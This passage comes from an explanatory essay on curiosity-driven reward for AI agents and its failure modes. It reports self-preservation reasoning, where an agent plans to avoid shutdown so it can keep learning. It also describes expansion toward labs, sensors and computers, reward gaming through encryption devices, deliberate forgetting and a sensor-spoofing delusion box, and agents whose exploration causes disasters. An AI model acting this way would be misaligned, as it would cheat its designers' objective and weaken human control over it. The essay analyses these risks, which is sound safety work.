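After building a few devices, the agent can predict that the next stream will consist of encrypted 1s. It still has to store the whole stream until it has the key, so its reward will be as large as before. Being able to predict this therefore gives the agent a reason to build more devices.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's definition of interestingness would not help either. They measure how interesting a new object is by how much progress the agent can expect from compressing it together with everything it already knows. The most interesting objects help the agent find shorter descriptions of its existing knowledge. A key does this extremely well, since its 128 incompressible bits shorten a stored stream by almost a million bits.

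An agent with a speed prior might ignore its first encrypted stream. But if it could learn different expectations for different kinds of object, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest, it would expect large rewards from these devices after seeing a few keys.

A designer could reward only savings that the agent didn't expect. This would end the reward from familiar devices, but the agent would also get no reward for learning from a textbook that taught it exactly as much as it had expected.

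Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and positive weights for books and pictures of human faces. He considers this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. Yudkowsky is sceptical of such repairs in general, because ruling out one bad option often leaves a similar one as the next best. For instance, a device could encrypt a copy of a book that the agent already knows. Once the device revealed the key, the agent could compress the encrypted copy to almost nothing, and the designer would have to decide whether this counts as compressing a book.

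### Is the objective at fault?

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that the objective is sound and the trouble is that a real agent is embedded in the world it studies, so it can interfere with the things that determine its reward. This explanation doesn't fit the encryption device very well. The device is outside the agent, it displays a real key, and the agent really does find a shorter description of its record. The device would produce just as much reward if the agent's program ran on a separate computer that the agent couldn't touch.

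The agent produces the data on which its progress is measured, and Schmidhuber wants agents to do this. He describes artists as people who create data with regularities that are new to them, and says he found it extremely rewarding to discover the simple geometry behind two of his own drawings after hundreds of failed attempts. The agent that builds an encryption device, by contrast, already knows everything about the stream except an arbitrary number. The fault lies in the objective, because the reward formula doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of progress.

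A better objective might reward the agent for the structure it learns rather than the bits it saves. Finzi and colleagues measure this structure as *epiplexity*. For an observer with limited computing power, they find the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. The information in that model is the epiplexity, and the part of the data that the model can't predict is the time-bounded entropy. Revealing a key removes almost a million bits of entropy but adds at most a few hundred bits to the model. A reward for new structure would therefore be small for each device.

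Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity for choosing training data and haven't tested it as an intrinsic reward. An agent rewarded for epiplexity could also create new structure by running simulations. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules for switching cells on and off produce objects that move and interact. An observer too limited to simulate every cell can still learn how these objects behave.

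It isn't clear that an agent would be cheating if it manufactured its own learning progress. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a real system that generated its own data by playing board games against itself under fixed rules. It reached a superhuman level without studying any human games, and what it learned was useful. Yudkowsky and Looks offer only thought experiments, in which the agent mostly learns random numbers.

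### Rewards that last

Looks has another reason to doubt that compression progress explains human curiosity. People often prefer rewards that arrive slowly to rewards they can use up all at once, even if the slow ones add up to less. He attributes this to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward r that is t days away has a present value of about r/(1 + t).

Suppose someone can have a reward of 5 on one day or 9 on the next. When the earlier day is ten days away, the rewards are worth 5/11 = 0.45 and 9/12 = 0.75, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. When the earlier day comes, the rewards are worth 5 and 9/2 = 4.5, and the person takes the smaller one. With *exponential discounting*, each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, so the preference never reverses.

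Looks applies this to a complex painting that people can only view one part at a time. Under Schmidhuber's principle, the best sequence of glances is the one that brings the most quickly learnable progress, but someone who discounts hyperbolically will choose glances that reward them sooner and spoil some of the later reward. Looks calls this *premature satiation*. He proposes that people find experiences most rewarding when the experience itself limits how fast they can take in the progress. For example, a detective story limits this in a way that a summary naming the murderer doesn't.

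An encryption device would therefore disappoint people because it compresses data they don't care about and delivers almost all of its reward at once. Looks cites evidence that people and many animals discount hyperbolically, but the link to compression is his own proposal, and he reports no experiment testing it. An artificial agent with exponential discounting would not need protection from premature satiation.

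### Forgetting in order to relearn

An agent could also earn reward by erasing knowledge and relearning it. Learning the lamp's rule reduced the agent's record from 810 bits to 50, a gain of 760. If the agent erases the rule and learns it again, the loss and the gain cancel under signed progress, as they did for the robot and its cup. If later rewards count for less, the total is negative. Absolute progress rewards both the loss and the gain, giving the agent 1,520 bits per cycle. A designer who rewards improvements but ignores losses would give it 760.

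The same-history rule doesn't prevent this by itself. Schmidhuber's compressor loop measures only the change within each round. If the agent erased the learned rule from its compressor between rounds, neither round would count the loss. The next round would start with the damaged compressor and reward the agent with 760 bits for repairing it. To prevent this, the loop would have to keep the last compressor it tested and start the next round from it.

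The agent could also delete the old flashes along with the rule and then watch 400 new ones. Both compressors would be tested on the same new record, and rediscovering the rule would yield a reward of another 760 bits. Schmidhuber's framework rules this out by requiring the agent to store everything, but practical systems usually keep only part of their history. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it.

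In Schmidhuber's basic design, the controller's actions affect the outside world but not the compressor. But he suggests pairing the drive with a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will serve its objective. If that objective is to maximise total intrinsic reward and the designer has left one of these gaps open, the machine might be able to prove that erasing the rule is useful.

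Experiments have shown agents forgetting by accident and then relearning, as the robot in *CURIOUS* did. The claim that an agent would forget deliberately rests on an argument about what the reward would encourage.

### Staying slow to learn

An agent could delay learning something instead of erasing what it has learned. This doesn't increase the total reward if that total depends only on the first and last errors, because the agent gets the same reward later. Delay can increase the total under compression progress, because every observation the agent stores at full length adds to the space it can save later by compressing.

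Learning the lamp's rule after 400 flashes saves 760 bits, and learning it after 4,000 saves 7,960. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the agent does best to wait until just before the end of its life to learn it. If each flash of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%, the best time to learn the rule is after about 1,020 flashes, when it saves about 2,000 bits.

To follow this strategy, the agent would have to suspect that a rule existed and be able to stop its compressor from finding it. With an encryption device, the agent would only have to cover the display and let the stream run longer before looking at the key.

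If the reward compares the current model with an older one, an agent that could choose the interval between them could also earn more by making it longer. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.5 to 0 in one step and stays there. If the agent compares each model with the one from the step before, it earns 0.5 once. If it compares each model with the one from 1,000 steps earlier, it earns 0.5 at each of the next 1,000 steps, or 500 in total. In the experiments by Achiam and Sastry and by Kim and colleagues, the designers set the interval or the speed at which the old network followed the new one. These arguments about slow learning come from the formulas, and those experiments didn't test them.

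### False observations

An agent that could control its own sensors wouldn't need to build anything in the outside world. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with a hypothetical device called the *delusion box*. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. At each step, the agent sends the box a program that can leave the observation as it is or replace it with something else. Ring and Orseau ask whether four kinds of idealised agent would use it:

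- An agent that seeks outside rewards would make the box show it the maximum reward at every step.
- An agent that seeks a particular goal would produce the shortest series of observations that makes the goal appear achieved.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions would replace the world with a sequence it could predict perfectly.
- An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently.

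They calculate that the reward-seeking agent will use the box by the time it believes with a probability above 1/(2 − r) that the box exists, where r is its expected reward without the box on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It can learn at most that its world contains a delusion box from output it has programmed itself. To find out which of the worlds with such a box it is in, it has to look at what is behind the box. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They ran no experiments and describe most of their results as statements supported by arguments rather than as theorems with proofs.

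None of the four agents seeks compression progress. An agent that did would have no use for a constant picture, because it would soon stop making progress on it. But if the delusion box could generate and store a random key, it could show the agent an encrypted stream and later reveal the key. The agent would earn the same reward as from Yudkowsky's device, without learning anything about the world behind the box.

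*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent's goal should depend on its model of the world rather than directly on its observations. An accurate model would identify the box as the source of the encrypted stream, so a designer could exclude that stream when calculating progress. An inaccurate model can cause simpler failures, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Even a perfect model would not solve the problem of the encryption device, because the device and its key are real parts of the world.

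## Would such a drive restrain a capable agent or expand its reach?

An agent that kept building encryption devices would need materials, electricity and a lot of storage. One that studied the world might need laboratories and telescopes. A drive for progress could keep these demands modest, because the agent gets bored with each thing it masters, but it could also increase them, because the agent then needs something new to learn.

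### The case for restraint

A robot that gets a point for every cup on a shelf gets as much for the thousandth cup as for the first, so it always has a reason to find more cups and shelves. A robot rewarded for learning progress stops getting reward from cups once it can place them reliably. Apart from the loopholes of forgetting and encrypted boxes, this limits how much the robot repeats any one skill. It doesn't limit the robot's reach, because when the reward for cups stops, the robot has a reason to look elsewhere for something to learn.

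The drive also keeps an agent from spending endless resources on noise. This protects against pointless activities, but many harmful activities are learnable. What counts as noise also depends on the learner's computing power, so an agent could make progress on some of it by getting a bigger computer.

The remaining argument is that an agent with limited initial uncertainty has less and less to gain. But an agent that only ranks its options will keep pursuing tiny gains, as the example of the two bells showed. Shrinking gains change its behaviour only if it weighs them against something else, such as an outside reward. If an outside task offers 0.05 per step, the agent will work on that task once its expected progress falls below 0.05. How far it extends its reach then depends on what the task rewards.

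### The case for expansion

An agent that plans ahead has a reason to keep running for as long as it expects to learn. If it expects progress of 0.01 a day for the next 1,000 days, it would lose a total of 10 in expected progress by being off for that time. For an agent that seeks knowledge, permanent shutdown is a trap like the others it avoids. But this applies only if the agent looks far enough ahead and its world model covers its own shutdown. The robots with intelligent adaptive curiosity looked only one step ahead. This drive would also give an agent with nothing left to learn no reason to prefer staying on.

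More sensors can bring more progress. A sensor with four possible readings yields at most 2 bits of information gain per step on average, and a second one raises that limit to 4. But the second sensor adds information gain only if it shows the agent something it doesn't already know. A second camera pointed at the familiar lamp would add none if the agent already knew that both cameras were accurate. Compression progress could still reward the agent for using the second camera. If the compressor at first treated that camera's 400 flashes as a separate record, they would take another 800 bits, and the agent would save nearly all of them when it noticed that the two records match.

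Extra computing power lets an agent learn sooner and find regularities that a smaller computer would miss, but it can't raise a limit set by the agent's initial uncertainty.

All these acquisitions take time, so whether they are worthwhile depends partly on the agent's patience. Suppose an agent makes progress of 0.05 per step and could raise this to 0.10 by spending 100 steps getting access to a laboratory, learning nothing in the meantime. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, staying put is worth 5.0 and getting access is worth 3.7. If each step reduces it by only 0.1%, staying is worth 50 and getting access about 90. These figures assume that progress continues at the same rate forever. If the agent's current work were about to stop yielding progress, even the impatient agent would do better to seek access. Boredom therefore strengthens the case for expansion by lowering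 the value of staying put.

Schmidhuber expects expansion. In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that AIs that set their own goals will go where most of the physical resources are, to build more and bigger AIs. The experiments described so far provide little evidence either way, because their agents could not add sensors or processors to themselves. The argument is also about what the reward favours, and a trained agent may never discover the best way to earn that reward.

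### Inq, whose exploration dies away

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an idealised agent that explores less as it runs out of things to learn. They call it Inq, for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually does whatever it expects to bring the most outside reward, but sometimes it sets off on an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps that maximises its expected information gain. At each step, the probability that it takes an expedition's next action is

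the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain,

where η is a constant that the designer sets. For a one-step expedition the probability can't exceed 1/2. With η = 1, the value in their experiments, an expected gain of 0.3 leads to a 30% chance of exploring, and an expected gain of 0.01 to a 1% chance. Longer expeditions have lower limits, and Inq decides again at every step whether to continue.

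Inq assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. There are infinitely many environments, but Cohen and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the entropy is finite, which makes the exploration fade. Suppose a two-step expedition kept offering a gain of at least 0.05. Inq would take each step with a probability of at least 5%, so it would complete the expedition at least once in 400 opportunities on average. Each opportunity would then yield an expected gain of at least 0.000125. The total expected gain can't exceed the prior's entropy, so if that entropy were 4, in the same units, Inq could expect at most 32,000 separate opportunities of this kind. The same reasoning applies to any length of expedition and any positive gain, so the probability of exploring goes to zero.

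Inq may still keep exploring forever. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, though it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is *strongly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that with probability 1 its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. No computer can run Inq exactly, so they tested an approximation in grids with one reward dispenser. It did about as well as BayesExp, the agent with a threshold for exploring. In the larger grid it also beat Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were real.

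The phrase "from wherever it is" seriously weakens the definition. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself on its first step also meets the definition, because no policy could earn anything from there.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

A year later, the same team showed that the guarantee itself is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is sure to become strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

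Suppose the agent has pressed a red button ten times without earning anything. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent never presses the button again, it will fail to become optimal in that environment, which breaks the guarantee. After the eleventh press, the same argument applies to the twelfth, so the agent has to keep pressing the button as long as it can. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and pressing less and less often only delays its destruction.

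The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. An agent already receiving such reward could safely ignore the button. However, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even without this assumption. BayesExp and Thompson sampling are only guaranteed to earn close to optimal reward on average over their lifetimes, and the theorem for them covers only dangers that the agent has the opportunity to bring about in a steady fraction of its steps.

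If the event is the agent's destruction, the alternative is that the agent loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities. They compare it to a mental hospital keeping pens away from patients. But they acknowledge that, depending on how destruction is defined, it could become inaccessible without the agent being truly incapacitated. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out an agent that has become very hard to destroy.

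The same proof applies to events other than the agent's destruction, such as an accident that kills bystanders, if the agent keeps having the opportunity to cause them. An agent's exploration can therefore fade to almost nothing and still eventually cause any particular disaster within its reach. But the result depends on the guarantee of optimality, which most practical agents lack, so it doesn't cover every agent with a progress reward.

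An agent can escape the theorem by giving up exploration. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the moment never comes. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.59, so it is worth trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn anything is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so an agent that maximises its expected reward never tries again, and accepts a chance of about 1% that it will miss the better action for the rest of its life.

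### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. At each step it either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or hands control to the mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, about the environment or about how the mentor behaves, the more likely it is to hand over control. Like Inq, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

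In the long run, Mentee provably does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and it may do better. The mentor needn't be an expert. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial lists of possible environments and mentors include the true ones, that both lists have finite entropy, and that Mentee doesn't keep looking further and further ahead.

Cohen and colleagues don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it might generalise badly from what it has learned and end up in a disaster while pursuing reward. The guarantee would still hold, because the mentor could do no better from the same position.

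In their test, Mentee and the other agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. But none of them had a mentor, so the result shows the value of a mentor who knows where the traps are. To test whether expected information gain is a good guide to when to ask for help, Mentee would have to be compared with an agent that asked the same mentor at random times.

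### Would a curious AI protect people?

In July 2023, Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan for his new company, xAI. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports his view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find a world with humanity more interesting than one without it. He argued that people are probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together. Fortune (2023) quotes his prediction that such an AI would be "pro-humanity". He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

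Schmidhuber had made a different prediction years earlier, in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that AIs will be very interested in people as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. He expects them to become more interested in each other later and to move into space, where there is far more sunlight. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he adds that they will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anybody does with things they understand.

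Musk's plan depends on AIs staying interested in people, while Schmidhuber expects that interest to end and relies on the AIs having little reason to bother us afterwards. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants. But he concedes in The Hindu that people have accidentally exterminated many species. An AI that had lost interest in people could do the same to us. If it valued early progress more than late progress, it would also have a reason to use Earth's resources before leaving for space.

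Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply to Musk, objects that an AI's interest in people wouldn't protect them even while it lasted. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that curiosity seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and run simulations from then on. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that happy, healthy and free people aren't a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

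The AI might also finish studying people. Astral Codex Ten notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, found out what happened, and gone back to other experiments. People keep inventing things, so an AI might never finish learning about them. But a progress reward would keep it studying people only while they offered more progress than anything else it could study with the same resources. If their behaviour proved too hard to predict, the AI would get bored with them, as it does with static. It could learn some facts about people only by leaving them alone, much as an ecologist watches animals in the wild, but that would protect only as many people as the study needed, and only until it ended.

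It is also unclear how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that passes every test of curiosity in training because its goal is to know where every atom in the solar system is. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that no uncertainty remained. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, describes maximal curiosity as about as hard to instil as good values. If Anyone Builds It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That episode shows how an instruction to a language model can misfire, but it didn't test a reward for learning progress.

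### Four design choices

**A fixed or an open set of things to model.** A fixed list of possible worlds with finite entropy limits total information gain, but the true world may not be on the list. For example, an agent that considered only machines whose bells ring within ten presses would stop learning about one whose bell rings on the twentieth. Inq avoids most of this risk by including every computable environment, but this also makes it impossible for any computer to run. *RemoteZero* comes closest to a test, but there the experimenters decided when to add data.

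An absolute threshold, unlike a ranking, lets an agent stop exploring, but the agent will sometimes miss a late discovery. Wang and colleagues' stopping rule raised the accuracy of language models. The most relevant result for safety is BayesExp's failure in the grid with traps. A threshold limits how often an agent explores, but it doesn't steer the agent away from dangerous places.

The effect of a penalty on data and computation depends on whether the designer divides the reward by the penalty or subtracts the penalty from the reward. In this invented example, the penalty is 0.01 per unit of computation.

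| Option | Expected progress | Units of computation | Progress per unit | Progress minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an old experiment | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | −0.008 |
| Study a new database | 0.20 | 50 | 0.004 | −0.30 |
| Rent a second computer and study more data | 0.60 | 100 | 0.006 | −0.40 |

An agent that maximises progress per unit rents the second computer, while one that subtracts the cost from its progress does nothing, if doing nothing is free. Schmidhuber expects his agents to prefer data that takes little computation to compress, but this preference only ranks their options, so it never makes them stop. Subtracting the cost does, but it also rules out research that needs a lot of work before it yields anything. It also restrains the agent only while the price stays high. At 0.005 per unit, renting the second computer yields a net gain of 0.10. A direct test of restraint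 would offer an agent extra computing power at different prices and record how much it took.

**Permission to invent goals.** In organism.earth's transcript, Schmidhuber argues that AIs that aren't free to set their own goals won't become as smart as those that are. Self-play experiments partly support him, since Bailey and colleagues' proposer was more useful when it kept learning. But that proposer could only write problems in Lean, and SAGG-RIAC's designer had defined the space of goals. A designer can therefore let an agent invent goals without giving it new tools or wider access, though the agent then misses whatever it could have learned outside those limits. An agent free to invent any goal could set itself the goal of finding computers that its designer doesn't penalize it for using.
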